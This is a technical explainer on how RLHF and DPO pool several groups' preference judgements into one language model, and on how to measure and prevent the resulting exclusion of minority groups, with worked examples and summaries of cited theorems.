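# Subgroup exclusion when one language model is aligned to several groups' preferences

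## How many people's preferences become one model

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants, first learn to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers then show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train the model towards the answers people pick. These people disagree, often on matters where nobody is wrong, such as how blunt or long an answer should be or how it should treat a political question. The usual method combines all their choices into one dataset and trains one model on it.

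Subgroup exclusion occurs when a group of people has almost no influence on a language model aligned to several groups' preferences. In this literature, a group is any set of people whose treatment a researcher assesses separately, either because they share an attribute such as age or nationality or because they like the same kind of answer. Even a group that supplied a large part of the preference judgements can be excluded, and understanding how requires following those judgements through the training.

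### From comparisons to scores

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail an early case, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the model to imitate and then ranked answers the model had produced. For each prompt (the user's question or instruction), a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so nine answers yielded 36 comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, the answer the contractor preferred and the answer the contractor ranked lower.

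From these comparisons the developers train a reward model, a network that gives every response a score. They need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two responses to it, r(x, y) is the score of response y, and P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) is the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂. The logistic function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point lead gives it 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it.

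Training then looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. It does so by lowering this loss:

L(r) = − average of log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all comparisons

where y⁺ is the response the rater chose and y⁻ the one the rater rejected. The loss is close to zero when the chosen response has a large lead, and it climbs when the rejected response is ahead.

### From scores to a policy

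The language model itself now comes back in, as a policy: a probability π(y | x) for every response y to every prompt x. The developers adjust the policy so that its responses score well, but they also hold it near a reference model π₀, usually the model as it stood before preference training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective:

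maximise over π: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The average is over prompts x and the policy's responses y. KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the policy's responses, and it is zero when both models give each response the same probability. The positive number β, the KL penalty, sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. Developers want some penalty because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it learned from, and because without one the policy can end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

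This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each response scaled up or down according to its score, and a small β makes the scaling steep.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the solution to express each score as β · log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. Putting that expression into the Bradley-Terry loss lets developers train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. DPO still uses the same pooled comparisons, so the effects of pooling remain.

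### The pooled preference is a weighted average

These formulas do not refer to individual raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as a gap in the framework, which does not specify whose preferences the model should follow when raters disagree.

To bring groups in, number them 1 to n and let each have its own probability of preferring y₁: P₁ for group 1, P₂ for group 2, and so on. Let w₁, w₂, …, wₙ be the shares of the comparisons that each group supplied for this pair of responses. Now draw one of those comparisons at random. With probability w₁ it came from group 1, and in that case the rater chose y₁ with probability P₁; the same holds for every other group. Adding up the cases gives

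P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₙPₙ

so the pooled preference is the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by their shares of the data. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, build their analysis on this identity. The weights are influence weights, and they need not match anybody's share of the population. They can also change from prompt to prompt, if one group rates mostly medical questions and another mostly poems. And each rater must belong to exactly one group. A woman of 70 counts among the women and among the old, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, warns against using the formula for groups that overlap like this.

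Suppose a share p of the comparisons for one pair of responses favored y₁, and the reward model predicts a share q. Its loss on that pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). The slope in q is −p/q + (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p. So a reward model with plenty of data, and enough flexibility to fit any score difference between the two responses, reproduces the pooled average by scoring y₁ higher than the other response by log(p/(1 − p)).

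### Sixty per cent want a direct answer

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) gives a simple example in which 60% of raters prefer direct responses and 40% prefer responses with caveats. Suppose the prompt asks whether a fixed-rate mortgage is a good idea, each group supplies comparisons in proportion to its size, and each group always picks its preferred kind of answer. The pooled preference for the direct answer is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and its score is higher than the other answer's by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

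At this stage the 40% have not vanished. Had the other group rated alone, the lead would have grown without limit, so the minority has pulled it down a long way. What they have not done is change which answer is ahead. And the number 0.6 fits many other populations equally well:

| Who the raters are | Pooled preference for the direct answer |
|---|---|
| 60% always pick the direct answer, 40% always pick caveats | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |
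| Everyone is torn and picks the direct answer six times in ten | 0.6 |
| 80% pick the direct answer seven times in ten, 20% pick it twice in ten | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6 |

A model that always answers directly mildly annoys the torn crowd in the second row, but it gives two in five people in the first row the wrong kind of answer every time. The reward model assigns identical scores in both cases. Under Bradley-Terry, full agreement produces a large lead and an even split produces none, so Gârbacea's claim that an averaged reward cannot tell them apart is too strong. An averaged reward does fail to distinguish two firm camps of equal size from a crowd of people who do not care.

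Comparisons also don't record how strongly raters prefer an answer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example in which an evaluator always values option A at 1, but values option B at 10 on 40% of occasions and at 0 on the rest. Option A wins 60% of the comparisons, although B has an average value of 4. The same arithmetic applies to groups of raters. If caveats are worth 10 to a 40% minority and nothing to the majority, while directness is worth 1 to everybody, the comparisons favour directness even though its average value is lower. *MixDPO* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the training objective, which assumes a single strength of preference for all comparisons, and replaces this with a distribution of strengths. A rater's consistency is a poor guide to strength in any case, because someone who picks caveats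 every time may care a great deal or may just reliably pick whichever answer they like slightly more.

Pooling also hides whether the same people keep losing. Suppose raters split 60 to 40 on each of three matters of taste (directness, formality and length). If the three tastes are unrelated, about 78% of people are in the minority at least once and only about 6% are in it all three times. If instead the same 40% hold the minority taste each time, they are a persistent minority who lose on everything, while the other 60% never lose. The pooled figures for each taste are the same in both cases.

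*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports an earlier result that identifying hidden types of rater requires rankings of three or more responses, so the groups cannot be recovered afterwards from comparisons of two responses alone. InstructGPT's contractors did produce longer rankings, but the training process split them into pairs.

The averaging also misleads people who check a finished model. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* describes a hypothetical yes-or-no question on which two groups of equal size have opposite leanings, and the model gets both groups exactly backwards. Its errors cancel, so its overall answer is an even split, which matches the population. The usual distance measure (0 for a perfect match, 1 for no overlap) is therefore 0 for the population but 0.6 for each group.

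### Three points at which a group can lose influence

**Who is asked.** A group that supplies no comparisons has an influence weight of zero before training begins. InstructGPT's 40 raters were mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia. OpenAI's researchers picked them with a screening test and wrote their instructions, and the prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues disclose this. They also checked whether the model suited only its own raters, and found that contractors who had contributed no training data preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor at about the same rate as the original raters. This is reassuring about the choice of those 40 people, but it is much weaker evidence about people whom the hiring firms never reach, because the additional contractors came from the same firms.

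In the running example, suppose that people who want caveats make up 40% of users but write only 10% of the comparisons. The pooled preference for directness then rises from 0.6 to 0.9, and its lead in score rises from 0.41 to 2.2, even though no one has changed their mind. If the same people wrote 55% of the comparisons, caveats would score higher than directness.

Even with perfect recruitment of raters, the reward model gives each response one score for all users. In the example, it ranks caveats second for everyone, including the users who want them. Its training data also usually doesn't show how raters split on any single prompt. To save money, OpenAI had most of InstructGPT's comparisons each labelled by a single contractor, so a 60 to 40 split could show up only across many similar prompts, where it looks the same as inconsistent rating. Those contractors agreed with one another about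 73% of the time.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, report that the developers of many prominent deployments deliberately take the majority vote on each pair of responses before they fit the reward model. A 60 to 40 split is then treated as 100 to 0 in training, so the minority's votes on that pair have no effect on the model.

**How the policy is trained on the reward.** Suppose the reward model has learned the pooled preference accurately and scores the direct answer 0.41 higher than the one with caveats. By the exact solution above, the policy's odds of answering directly are the reference model's odds multiplied by 1.5^(1/β). If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the policy answers directly 60% of the time when β is 1 and 98% of the time when β is 0.1. The minority's answer falls from two in five responses to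 about one in sixty, even though the raters and the scores are the same. Without the penalty, the model gives the majority's answer every time, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out. Halpern and colleagues note more generally that policy training can magnify errors that looked minor in the reward model.

The reference model also matters, and it can help the minority. If it gave caveats 80% of the time before training, the trained policy still gives them 73% of the time at β = 1, even though most raters prefer answers without them. At β = 0.1, it gives them only about 6% of the time. Even β = 1 serves neither group well, because a policy that splits its answers 60 to 40 does so for every user, and a person who wants caveats gets them only 40% of the time.

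### Where the subject comes from

In 2023, the critical review *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argued that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, and that current techniques treat differences among raters as noise, so "the majority wins". In 2024, Chakraborty and colleagues proved that training on a single reward can leave a group worse off than a model trained for that group alone would. The same year, *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* examined how policy training can lose minority preferences even when the reward is right.

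The term "exclusion" came from a different kind of model, in which several language models compete and each chooses which groups to align with. *LLM Active Alignment* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, February 2026) uses "political exclusion" for cases where all the competing models give some group a weight near zero (below 0.05).

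## What counts as excluding a group, and how to measure it

Wang and colleagues apply the 0.05 threshold to a group's weight, which is part of how the model was built, but users see only the model's answers. Other researchers measure exclusion by the answers, or by what would happen without the group's data. These measures often give conflicting results. A group with no weight can still get the answers it wants, and a group that supplies two fifths of the data may almost never get them.

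### Five measures

One measure is the influence weight, which for pooled comparisons is the group's share of the data. Wang and colleagues instead train one model per group and mix them:

π(y | x) = w₁ν₁(y | x) + w₂ν₂(y | x) + … + wₙνₙ(y | x)

where ν₁ is the model trained on group 1's data alone, and the weights add up to one. Anyone who has the training recipe and knows which rater belongs to which group can read off the weight at almost no cost. Someone who has only the finished model can't.

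A more direct test is to train the model again without the group. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, write the effect as

effect of removing S = f(model trained without S) − f(model trained on everything)

where S is the group's set of examples and f is any number the researcher wants to track, such as the share of direct answers or the error on a test set. This takes the original data, with every comparison traced to its group, and a full training run for each group. Researchers usually settle for an estimate. The standard shortcut, called an influence function, replaces the second training run with a calculation: how far would the model's parameters move if the group's examples counted for slightly less, and how much would that movement change f? Both steps are straight-line approximations, so the estimate for a group is just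 the sum of the estimates for its examples.

That sum goes wrong when the examples resemble one another, because each looks dispensable as long as its near-copies stay in the data. A group with a shared taste supplies this kind of data. Heo and colleagues add a correction for every pair of examples. The corrected sum matched the results of real retraining much better than the plain sum did on six combinations of dataset and model. Those models ranged from logistic regression to a small image network, so the test is weak evidence about chat assistants. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained GPT-2-type language models on controlled splits of the data. The examples with high influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property under study. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) adds that a single total can hide differences within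 the group.

The choice of f also matters. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses influence functions to filter noisy comparisons out of a reward model's training data. If the test set used to compute f mostly reflects the majority's taste, training on a minority's sincere choices will raise the test error, so those choices will look just like noise.

To find out how well a group fares, a researcher needs utilities: a number between 0 and 1 for how much each person values each response. Let V(g, π) be the average utility that group g gets from policy π. Let B(g) be the most the group could get from any single mix of answers that stays close enough to the reference model. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, divide one by the other:

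distortion of g = B(g) / V(g, π)

A distortion of 1 means the group gets as much as its best mix would give it, and a distortion of 2 means it gets half of that. Subtraction gives the alignment gap:

alignment gap of g = B(g) − V(g, π)

Since comparisons don't reveal utilities, Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees. They trained on one simulated comparison per person and held out other ratings to measure welfare. One method they tested, Nash learning, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head votes. Its worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning it got roughly 78% of what it could have had. Their own method, which gives different groups different mixes, lowered the distortion to 1.08 and raised that share to about 93%.

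The remaining measure compares the model's answers with the group's answers. The usual choice is total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · (sum over all answers y of |P(y) − Q(y)|)

where P is how often the group gives each answer and Q is how often the model does. A distance of 0.3 means that 30% of the model's answers would have to change for the two to match. This needs a survey of the group and access to the model's output, but nothing about training, so it suits released models. It also needs fixed answer options, or somebody to sort free text into categories. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* warns that the probability a model gives to an option's first token (the first fragment of text), the answers it produces when sampled and the percentages it reports when asked are different quantities. Researchers sometimes use the Kullback-Leibler divergence instead, but that becomes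 infinite as soon as the group gives an answer that the model never gives.

### The measures on one example

In the mortgage question, with a 60 to 40 split, a reference model that gives each kind of answer equally often, and β at 0.1, the trained model answers directly 98.3% of the time. We assign a value of 1 to the kind of answer a person prefers and 0 to the other kind.

| Measure | Raters who want directness | Raters who want caveats |
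|---|---|---|
| Influence weight | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Change in the share of direct answers without their data | −98.3 points | +1.7 points |
| Alignment gap | 0.017 | 0.983 |
| Distortion | 1.02 | 59 |
| Total variation distance | 0.017 | 0.983 |

The caveats group is far from excluded when judged by its weight, but it has almost nothing on the other four measures. Removing its data moves the policy by less than two points, because the policy already hardly ever gave caveats. If f is instead the score difference in the reward model, the same removal looks enormous, because the difference goes from 0.41 to growing without limit.

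### Where the measures disagree

The opposite mismatch is just as easy to construct. Suppose that 70% of group 1, 70% of group 2 and 20% of group 3 would answer yes to a question, and a developer mixes the three group models with weights of 0.9, 0 and 0.1. The mixture answers yes 65% of the time. That is 0.05 away from group 2, which has no weight, and 0.45 away from group 3, whose weight is above the 0.05 threshold. Group 2 is well served because group 1 has similar preferences, but if group 1's preferences change, nothing keeps the model near group 2.

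A max-min objective gives some groups zero weight by design, because the developer maximises the lowest of the groups' average utilities. If these are 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, a small improvement for either of the two better-off groups doesn't change the objective, so both have zero weight and only the group at 0.4 affects the next training step. The weights can change during training. If the worst-off group catches up with the next one, the two share the weight. The worst-off group remains the only one with weight only if nothing can raise its average utility to the next group's level.

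Removing one group's comparisons at a time can fail to detect that group's influence. Suppose groups A and B each supply 40% of the comparisons and always pick the direct answer, while group C supplies 20% and always picks the answer with caveats. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the policy answers directly practically every time, so only C is badly served. The policy still answers directly 99.9% of the time if either A or B is removed, and removing C makes no visible difference. No group seems to matter when removed alone, but removing A and B together would make the model always give caveats.

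The alignment gap and the distortion can rank groups in opposite orders. Suppose one group gets a utility of 0.05 where it could have had 0.10, and another gets 0.60 where it could have had 0.90. The first group looks worse off by distortion (2 versus 1.5), but the second looks worse off by gap (0.30 versus 0.05). Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on where zero sits on the utility scale. Adding 0.1 to every utility changes the distortions to 1.33 and 1.43, which reverses their order, but leaves both gaps unchanged. The gap is therefore the safer measure unless zero has a clear meaning.

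Neither distortion nor the gap can detect exclusion in a group that is evenly split. If half the people over 60 want caveats and half want a direct answer, every mix of answers, including the best one, gives them 0.5 on average, so the distortion is 1 and the gap is zero whatever a shared model does. Brodkey and colleagues use an example of this form to show that distortion can fall below 1. A policy that distinguished the two kinds of user could give everyone the answer they want, and the group's distortion would be one half.

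Measuring distance after averaging over groups can hide large errors for each group. In the earlier example from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a model matches the population exactly but misses each of two groups by 0.6. The groups choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, but the model gives 20% and 80%, respectively. This can only happen if the model answers differently for each group, because a shared mix that matches two equal groups combined can't be more than 0.5 from either. Here, a shared even mix would be 0.3 from each. The survey's example therefore shows a risk with models that tailor their answers to each group incorrectly.

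A model can also be close to a group's answers overall and still miss a view that some of the group hold. The survey gives a question with three answers, which 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose. A model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0% is only 0.1 away from the group's distribution, but it never gives the answer that one in ten of the group would give.

### How small is near zero?

Wang and colleagues worked with five or six groups. With five, an equal share is 0.20, so their threshold of 0.05 is a quarter of an equal share. With more groups, 0.05 is a larger fraction of an equal share. With more than 20, at least one group must fall below the threshold even if the developer treats them all alike.

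Whether a group meets the threshold also depends on how the groups are defined. A group with a weight of 0.08 passes, but if it is split by age into two halves with weights of 0.04 each, both count as excluded, even though the model has not changed. Researchers can unintentionally make exclusion appear or disappear this way by using the categories their dataset came with.

Giving every group an equal weight has the reverse problem. If five groups each have a weight of 0.20, splitting one of them in two gives each of the six 0.17, so the people in the split group now hold 0.33 in total. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* points out that splitting a perspective can raise its influence this way even when nobody's views change.

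Dividing each group's weight by its share of the population removes part of the difficulty. Both halves of an evenly split group then have the same ratio as the whole. The following five groups are invented:

| Group | Population share | Influence weight | Below 0.05? | Weight ÷ share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.08 | no | 0.20 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.03 | yes | 1.00 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.01 | yes | 0.25 |
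| D | 0.25 | 0.40 | no | 1.60 |
| E | 0.28 | 0.48 | no | 1.71 |

The fixed threshold flags B, whose weight is exactly proportional to its size, but misses A, the largest group, which has a fifth of the weight its size would give it. A threshold of 0.3 on the ratio flags A and C instead. That seems much closer to what people mean by exclusion, though 0.3 is as arbitrary as 0.05.

The ratio still depends partly on how people are grouped. A group's ratio is the average of its parts' ratios, weighted by their size, so a group with a ratio of 1 may consist of one half at 1.9 and another at 0.1. The ratio also depends on which population we divide by. In the earlier variant of the mortgage example, people who wanted caveats were 40% of users and wrote 10% of the comparisons, so their ratio is 0.25 against the users and 1 against the raters. A group with 1% of the population and a weight of 0.01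 has a ratio of 1, but if training amplifies majorities, the model may still never follow the group's preferences.

### Overlapping groups and small samples

The alignment gap, distortion and total variation distance still work when groups overlap, unlike influence weights. A researcher can compute them for women and for people over 60, counting a 70-year-old woman in both. Training is harder because the model gives her only one mix of answers, even though she belongs to both groups. A developer could treat every combination of attributes as its own group, but ten yes-or-no attributes allow 1,024 combinations, most of them with very few people.

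Brodkey and colleagues avoid this by training one policy to meet a guarantee for every named group at once, even when the groups overlap. Adding named groups increases the error only slightly, since the error depends on their number only through a logarithm. The error is larger for small groups because it shrinks with the square root of the number of people sampled from the group. For a group that makes up 1% of the sample, it is about ten times the error for the whole population. The guarantee covers only groups named beforehand, so good results for women and for people over 60 don't establish a good result for women over 60.

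Small samples can also make a well-served group look excluded. Suppose half of a group would answer yes to a question, and the model answers yes half the time. A survey of 25 respondents will typically miss the group's true figure by about 8 percentage points, so the model will appear to be off by that much even though it matches the group exactly. With 1,000 respondents, the error is about 1 point. A researcher who compares many small groups and reports the worst one will therefore tend to pick out sampling error. Small surveys can also miss rare views entirely. If one person in ten holds a view, there is a 12% chance that none of 20 respondents will mention it.

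*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests using data from the other groups to stabilize estimates for small groups, provided the researcher states the assumptions behind this. It also recommends testing the model on questions where the groups agree. If the model's answers differ by group on these questions, it is stereotyping people, and a study that uses only divisive questions would not detect this.

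### Proportional influence and welfare floors

None of this settles how much influence a group ought to have. One answer is influence in proportion to size. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, state it as an axiom, a property that a good method should always have. For every response y,

π(y) / (share of people whose first choice is y) ≥ α

where α lies above 0 and is at most 1. If α is 1, a response that 40% of people like best appears 40% of the time. In the mortgage example, α is 1 when β is 1 and about 0.04 when β is 0.1.

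Kim and colleagues object to methods that let the slightest majority decide everything. If 50.1% of people are on one side, training that simply maximises the reward gives that side every answer, and if a few people change their minds, the other side gets every answer instead. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that pooled training has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice, which is proportional. The two results are compatible because they make different assumptions about how the reward model is used. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the finished model chooses between two answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts, while Kim and colleagues assume that training pushes the reward as high as it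 will go. The mortgage example behaves like the former at β = 1 and like the latter when β is near zero.

The axiom depends only on first choices, which is a serious limitation. For example, two equal groups might have opposite favourites, each worth 1 to its own group and 0 to the other, while a compromise is worth 0.9 to everybody. A model that always gives the compromise has an α of 0 because it never gives either group's favourite. A perfectly proportional model gives each favourite half the time, which is worth an average of only 0.5 to each group, so almost anyone would prefer the compromise.

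Proportional influence also rules out Condorcet consistency, the principle that a response which beats every other in head-to-head votes should always win. Proportional influence is hard to achieve from ordinary pairwise data, because different populations can produce the same results. Kim and colleagues can therefore only put an upper limit on the share of people who rank each response first. For example, if a response loses some head-to-head vote 70 to 30, at most 30% of people can rank it first. Their method gives each response a probability proportional to its limit. They also prove that with M responses, no method that uses only pairwise results can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population.

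Results on real data can be better than the worst-case guarantee. On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, where the guaranteed α could be no higher than 0.1, the proposed method reached 0.49. Its choice beat a random film 60% of the time, while standard RLHF's choice did so 78% of the time but had an α of 0. When a small language model was fine-tuned on simulated preferences among ten colours, α was 0 to four decimal places with DPO and 0.09 with the proposed method, so even the proposed method gave some colour less than a tenth of its share. On simulated preferences about how expert an answer should be, α was 0.13 with DPO and 0.14 with the proposed method. That difference is close to a tie, because GPT-4.1 had to sort the answers into groups, which adds noise.

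Welfare floors take a different approach and promise each person or group a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues let a developer maximise total welfare subject to such floors, with welfare measured against a model that answers at random. They prove that the solution also maximises an ordinary weighted sum, but with different weights:

effective weight = w + η

Here w is the weight the developer chose. The extra term η is zero unless the floor binds, meaning the person or group would otherwise fall below it. A group can therefore have more protection than its weight in the training recipe suggests.

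Effective weights are still a poor guide to how well each group fares. Suppose two groups have weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and exactly opposite tastes, so that whatever one gains over random answers the other loses, up to a maximum of 1. Without a floor, the minority ends up at −1. A floor of −0.2 limits its loss to 0.2, and η is then 0.8, which raises the minority's effective weight to 0.9, the same as the majority's. A floor of −0.9 leaves the minority almost as badly off as it could be, yet it produces the same η and the same equal weights, because the two groups' pulls have to cancel wherever the floor stops the model.

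So the important choice is how high to set the floor on each person's outcome. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider setting it at zero, so that nobody does worse than under random answers, or at what each person would get if a randomly chosen person decided every question. A developer could also cap each person's loss at a fixed fraction of the most they could have gained, or raise the floor for everyone as high as possible, which is the max-min objective.

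In calculations based on the choices of 2,387 people who had compared language-model answers, pooled training and maximising total welfare each left some people worse off than random answers would have. Floors removed this harm up to the chosen level but lowered average welfare, mostly because of the floors for a small number of people. The calculations used preferences fitted to 15 features of the answers, and nobody trained a language model on them.

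Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to data collection in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, setting minimums for how accurately the training labels reflect each group's preferences. They prove that maximising average accuracy can leave a group with almost no accuracy, even when the budget for human labels could cover every group's minimum. If the groups don't overlap and the minimums are achievable, some choice of group weights allows a solution that meets them.

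### Is exclusion always a fault?

Whether a group counts as excluded depends partly on what the model is for. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* separates describing what people think from deciding how a system should act on it. A model that simulates public opinion is inaccurate if it drops a group's view. A tool for public debate, however, may reasonably give a neglected argument more than its share of space, which leaves less for common arguments. Ding and colleagues also allow for deliberately prioritizing one group, as when a tutoring assistant gives more weight to students who like to work through guiding questions than to those who want brief answers. The second group loses influence because the product isn't mainly for them.

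Proportional influence also makes little sense for questions of fact. If 40% of raters believe that a useless remedy cures an illness, a proportional model would recommend it 40% of the time. Those raters should get a respectful explanation of why the remedy doesn't work instead of a false answer.

The best counterargument is that most exclusion is not a decision of this kind. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that weights and floors give power to whoever sets them, but add that pooled training already sets weights through the choice of raters. Nobody has to defend those weights, because nobody wrote them down. A developer who excludes a group on purpose can at least give a reason and hear objections.

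Safety limits are the hardest case. Suppose 3% of raters prefer answers that help a user harass a named person, and the developer blocks such answers. On a prompt asking for this help, these raters have a large alignment gap and their favourite answer has zero probability. Few people would call this a fault, but a developer could use the same reasoning to declare an unpopular religious or political view unsafe and exclude the people who hold it. The survey includes a view in the range a model should cover if people regard it as "relevant or defensible". It adds that the outcome depends on who judges, so a dispute about which views to include becomes a dispute about who should judge them.

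It helps to apply limits to responses rather than to people. The 3% who prefer the harassing answer can lose that answer and keep their full weight on every other question. Researchers can also then separate the effect of the limit from the effect of pooling preferences in training. Suppose a group values its favourite response at 1, but that response breaks a safety rule. The group values its best permitted response at 0.7 and the model's actual response at 0.6. The rule accounts for 0.3 of the 0.4 gap, and pooling accounts for the other 0.1, which would need a separate justification even if the rule is justified.

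### What a study should report

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes a minimum reporting standard for work in this area. Researchers should state how they want the model to handle disagreement, whose judgements define success, and how they sampled those people. They should also explain how they collected the judgements and candidate responses, how they obtained the model's answers, and which metric they used to test their claim. For subgroups, they should add the size of each subgroup and the uncertainty of each estimate.

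A group's weight and its outcome can point in opposite directions, so a study should report at least one measure of each for every group. The first can be the influence weight or the effect of removal, and the second can be the alignment gap, the distortion or the distance. Studies that report removal should state f and whether they retrained the model or estimated the effect. Studies that use a threshold should also report the number of groups, each group's share of a named population, and the result under at least one other reasonable way of dividing people up. If a safety rule bars some responses, the study should report the gap both with and without them.

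## Theorems on learning one reward from several groups

A reward model trained on pooled comparisons reproduces the weighted average of the groups' preferences. When the groups differ, that average can't match all of them, so a single reward must misrepresent at least one group. Which groups it misrepresents, and by how much, depends on how their preferences differ.

### How far one reward must miss a group

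Chakraborty and colleagues proved a lower limit on the error. In their model, a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, such as length or politeness, and training finds the coefficients of that sum. Take the coefficients learned from the pooled data and the ones that fit a particular group's own preferences. The distance between them is at least

d · (1 − w) / (4R)

where w is the group's influence weight and R is an upper limit on the length of any response's feature vector. The factor d measures how distinctive the group is. To calculate it, choose another group, j, and take

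d = (distance from this group to j) − (largest distance from any other group to j)

These are total variation distances between preferences. On a single pair of responses, the distance between two groups is the difference between their probabilities of preferring the first response.

To illustrate the proof with numbers, suppose three groups prefer a direct answer to one with caveats 10%, 70% and 90% of the time, and supply 20%, 30% and 50% of the comparisons. We want to know how badly the pooled reward fits the first group, and we take the 90% group as j. The first group is 0.8 away from j and the middle group is 0.2 away, so d is 0.6.

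The pooled preference is an average, so its distance from j is at most the average of the groups' distances from j, which is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.22. The first group is 0.8 from j, so it is at least 0.8 − 0.22 = 0.58 from the pooled preference. Chakraborty and colleagues simplify the calculation by assigning everyone outside the first group the middle group's distance from j, which gives the weaker lower bound (1 − w) · d = 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

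The last step converts a difference in preference probabilities into a difference in coefficients. Moving the coefficients by one unit changes a preference probability by at most 4R, so a difference of 0.48 in probability requires a difference of at least 0.48/(4R) in the coefficients. Because the logistic curve's slope is at most 1/4, 4R could be replaced with R/2, which would make the published lower bound eight times larger.

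The factor 1 − w is the share of the data that comes from the other groups. With two groups, the distance from a group to the pooled preference is exactly 1 − w times the distance between the groups. In the mortgage example, the pooled preference of 0.6 is 0.6 away from the raters who always want caveats and 0.4 away from those who always want directness, so the reward misfits the majority too. The theorem shows dilution rather than exclusion, because the error grows steadily as a group's share shrinks, without any point at which the group suddenly drops out.

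It also leaves some badly served groups without a guarantee, because d is positive only if one group lies farther from j than all the others. If we split the first group into two halves with identical tastes, d falls to zero for both halves, even though the pooled reward fits them as badly as before. The proof also assumes unlimited data and that some set of coefficients reproduces the pooled preference exactly. The second assumption is usually false when there are more than two responses.

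Chakraborty and colleagues extend the limit to the trained policy and conclude that the group's alignment gap must be above zero. The printed theorem contains the product d(1 − w), but the last step of the proof requires its square, which is smaller (0.23 instead of 0.48 in the example). The limit also shrinks with the smallest probability that the policies give to any response, which is minuscule for a language model because it can produce a practically unlimited number of responses. The theorem is therefore not useful for estimating the gap's size, although minority groups did lose a good deal in the team's training experiments.

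### Pooled training ranks responses by Borda count

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a mixture of different ones. For example, suppose half the raters score three responses at 4, 2 and 0, and the other half are indifferent. In the pooled comparisons, the first response beats the second 69% of the time, and the second beats the third equally often. A Bradley-Terry model that matches these two figures must predict that the first beats the third 83% of the time, but the actual figure is 74%.

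Training therefore settles on a compromise, and Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which. The reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons a response would win against an alternative picked at random. (The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.) The result follows from a condition that holds wherever the loss is at its minimum. For every response a,

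sum over all responses c of σ(r(a) − r(c)) = sum over all responses c of P(a ≻ c)

where a response's comparison with itself counts as one half on both sides. The left side is the number of wins the reward model predicts for a, and the right side is the number it actually gets. Since the left side rises with a's score, the response with more wins must have the higher score. This assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model free to give each response any score.

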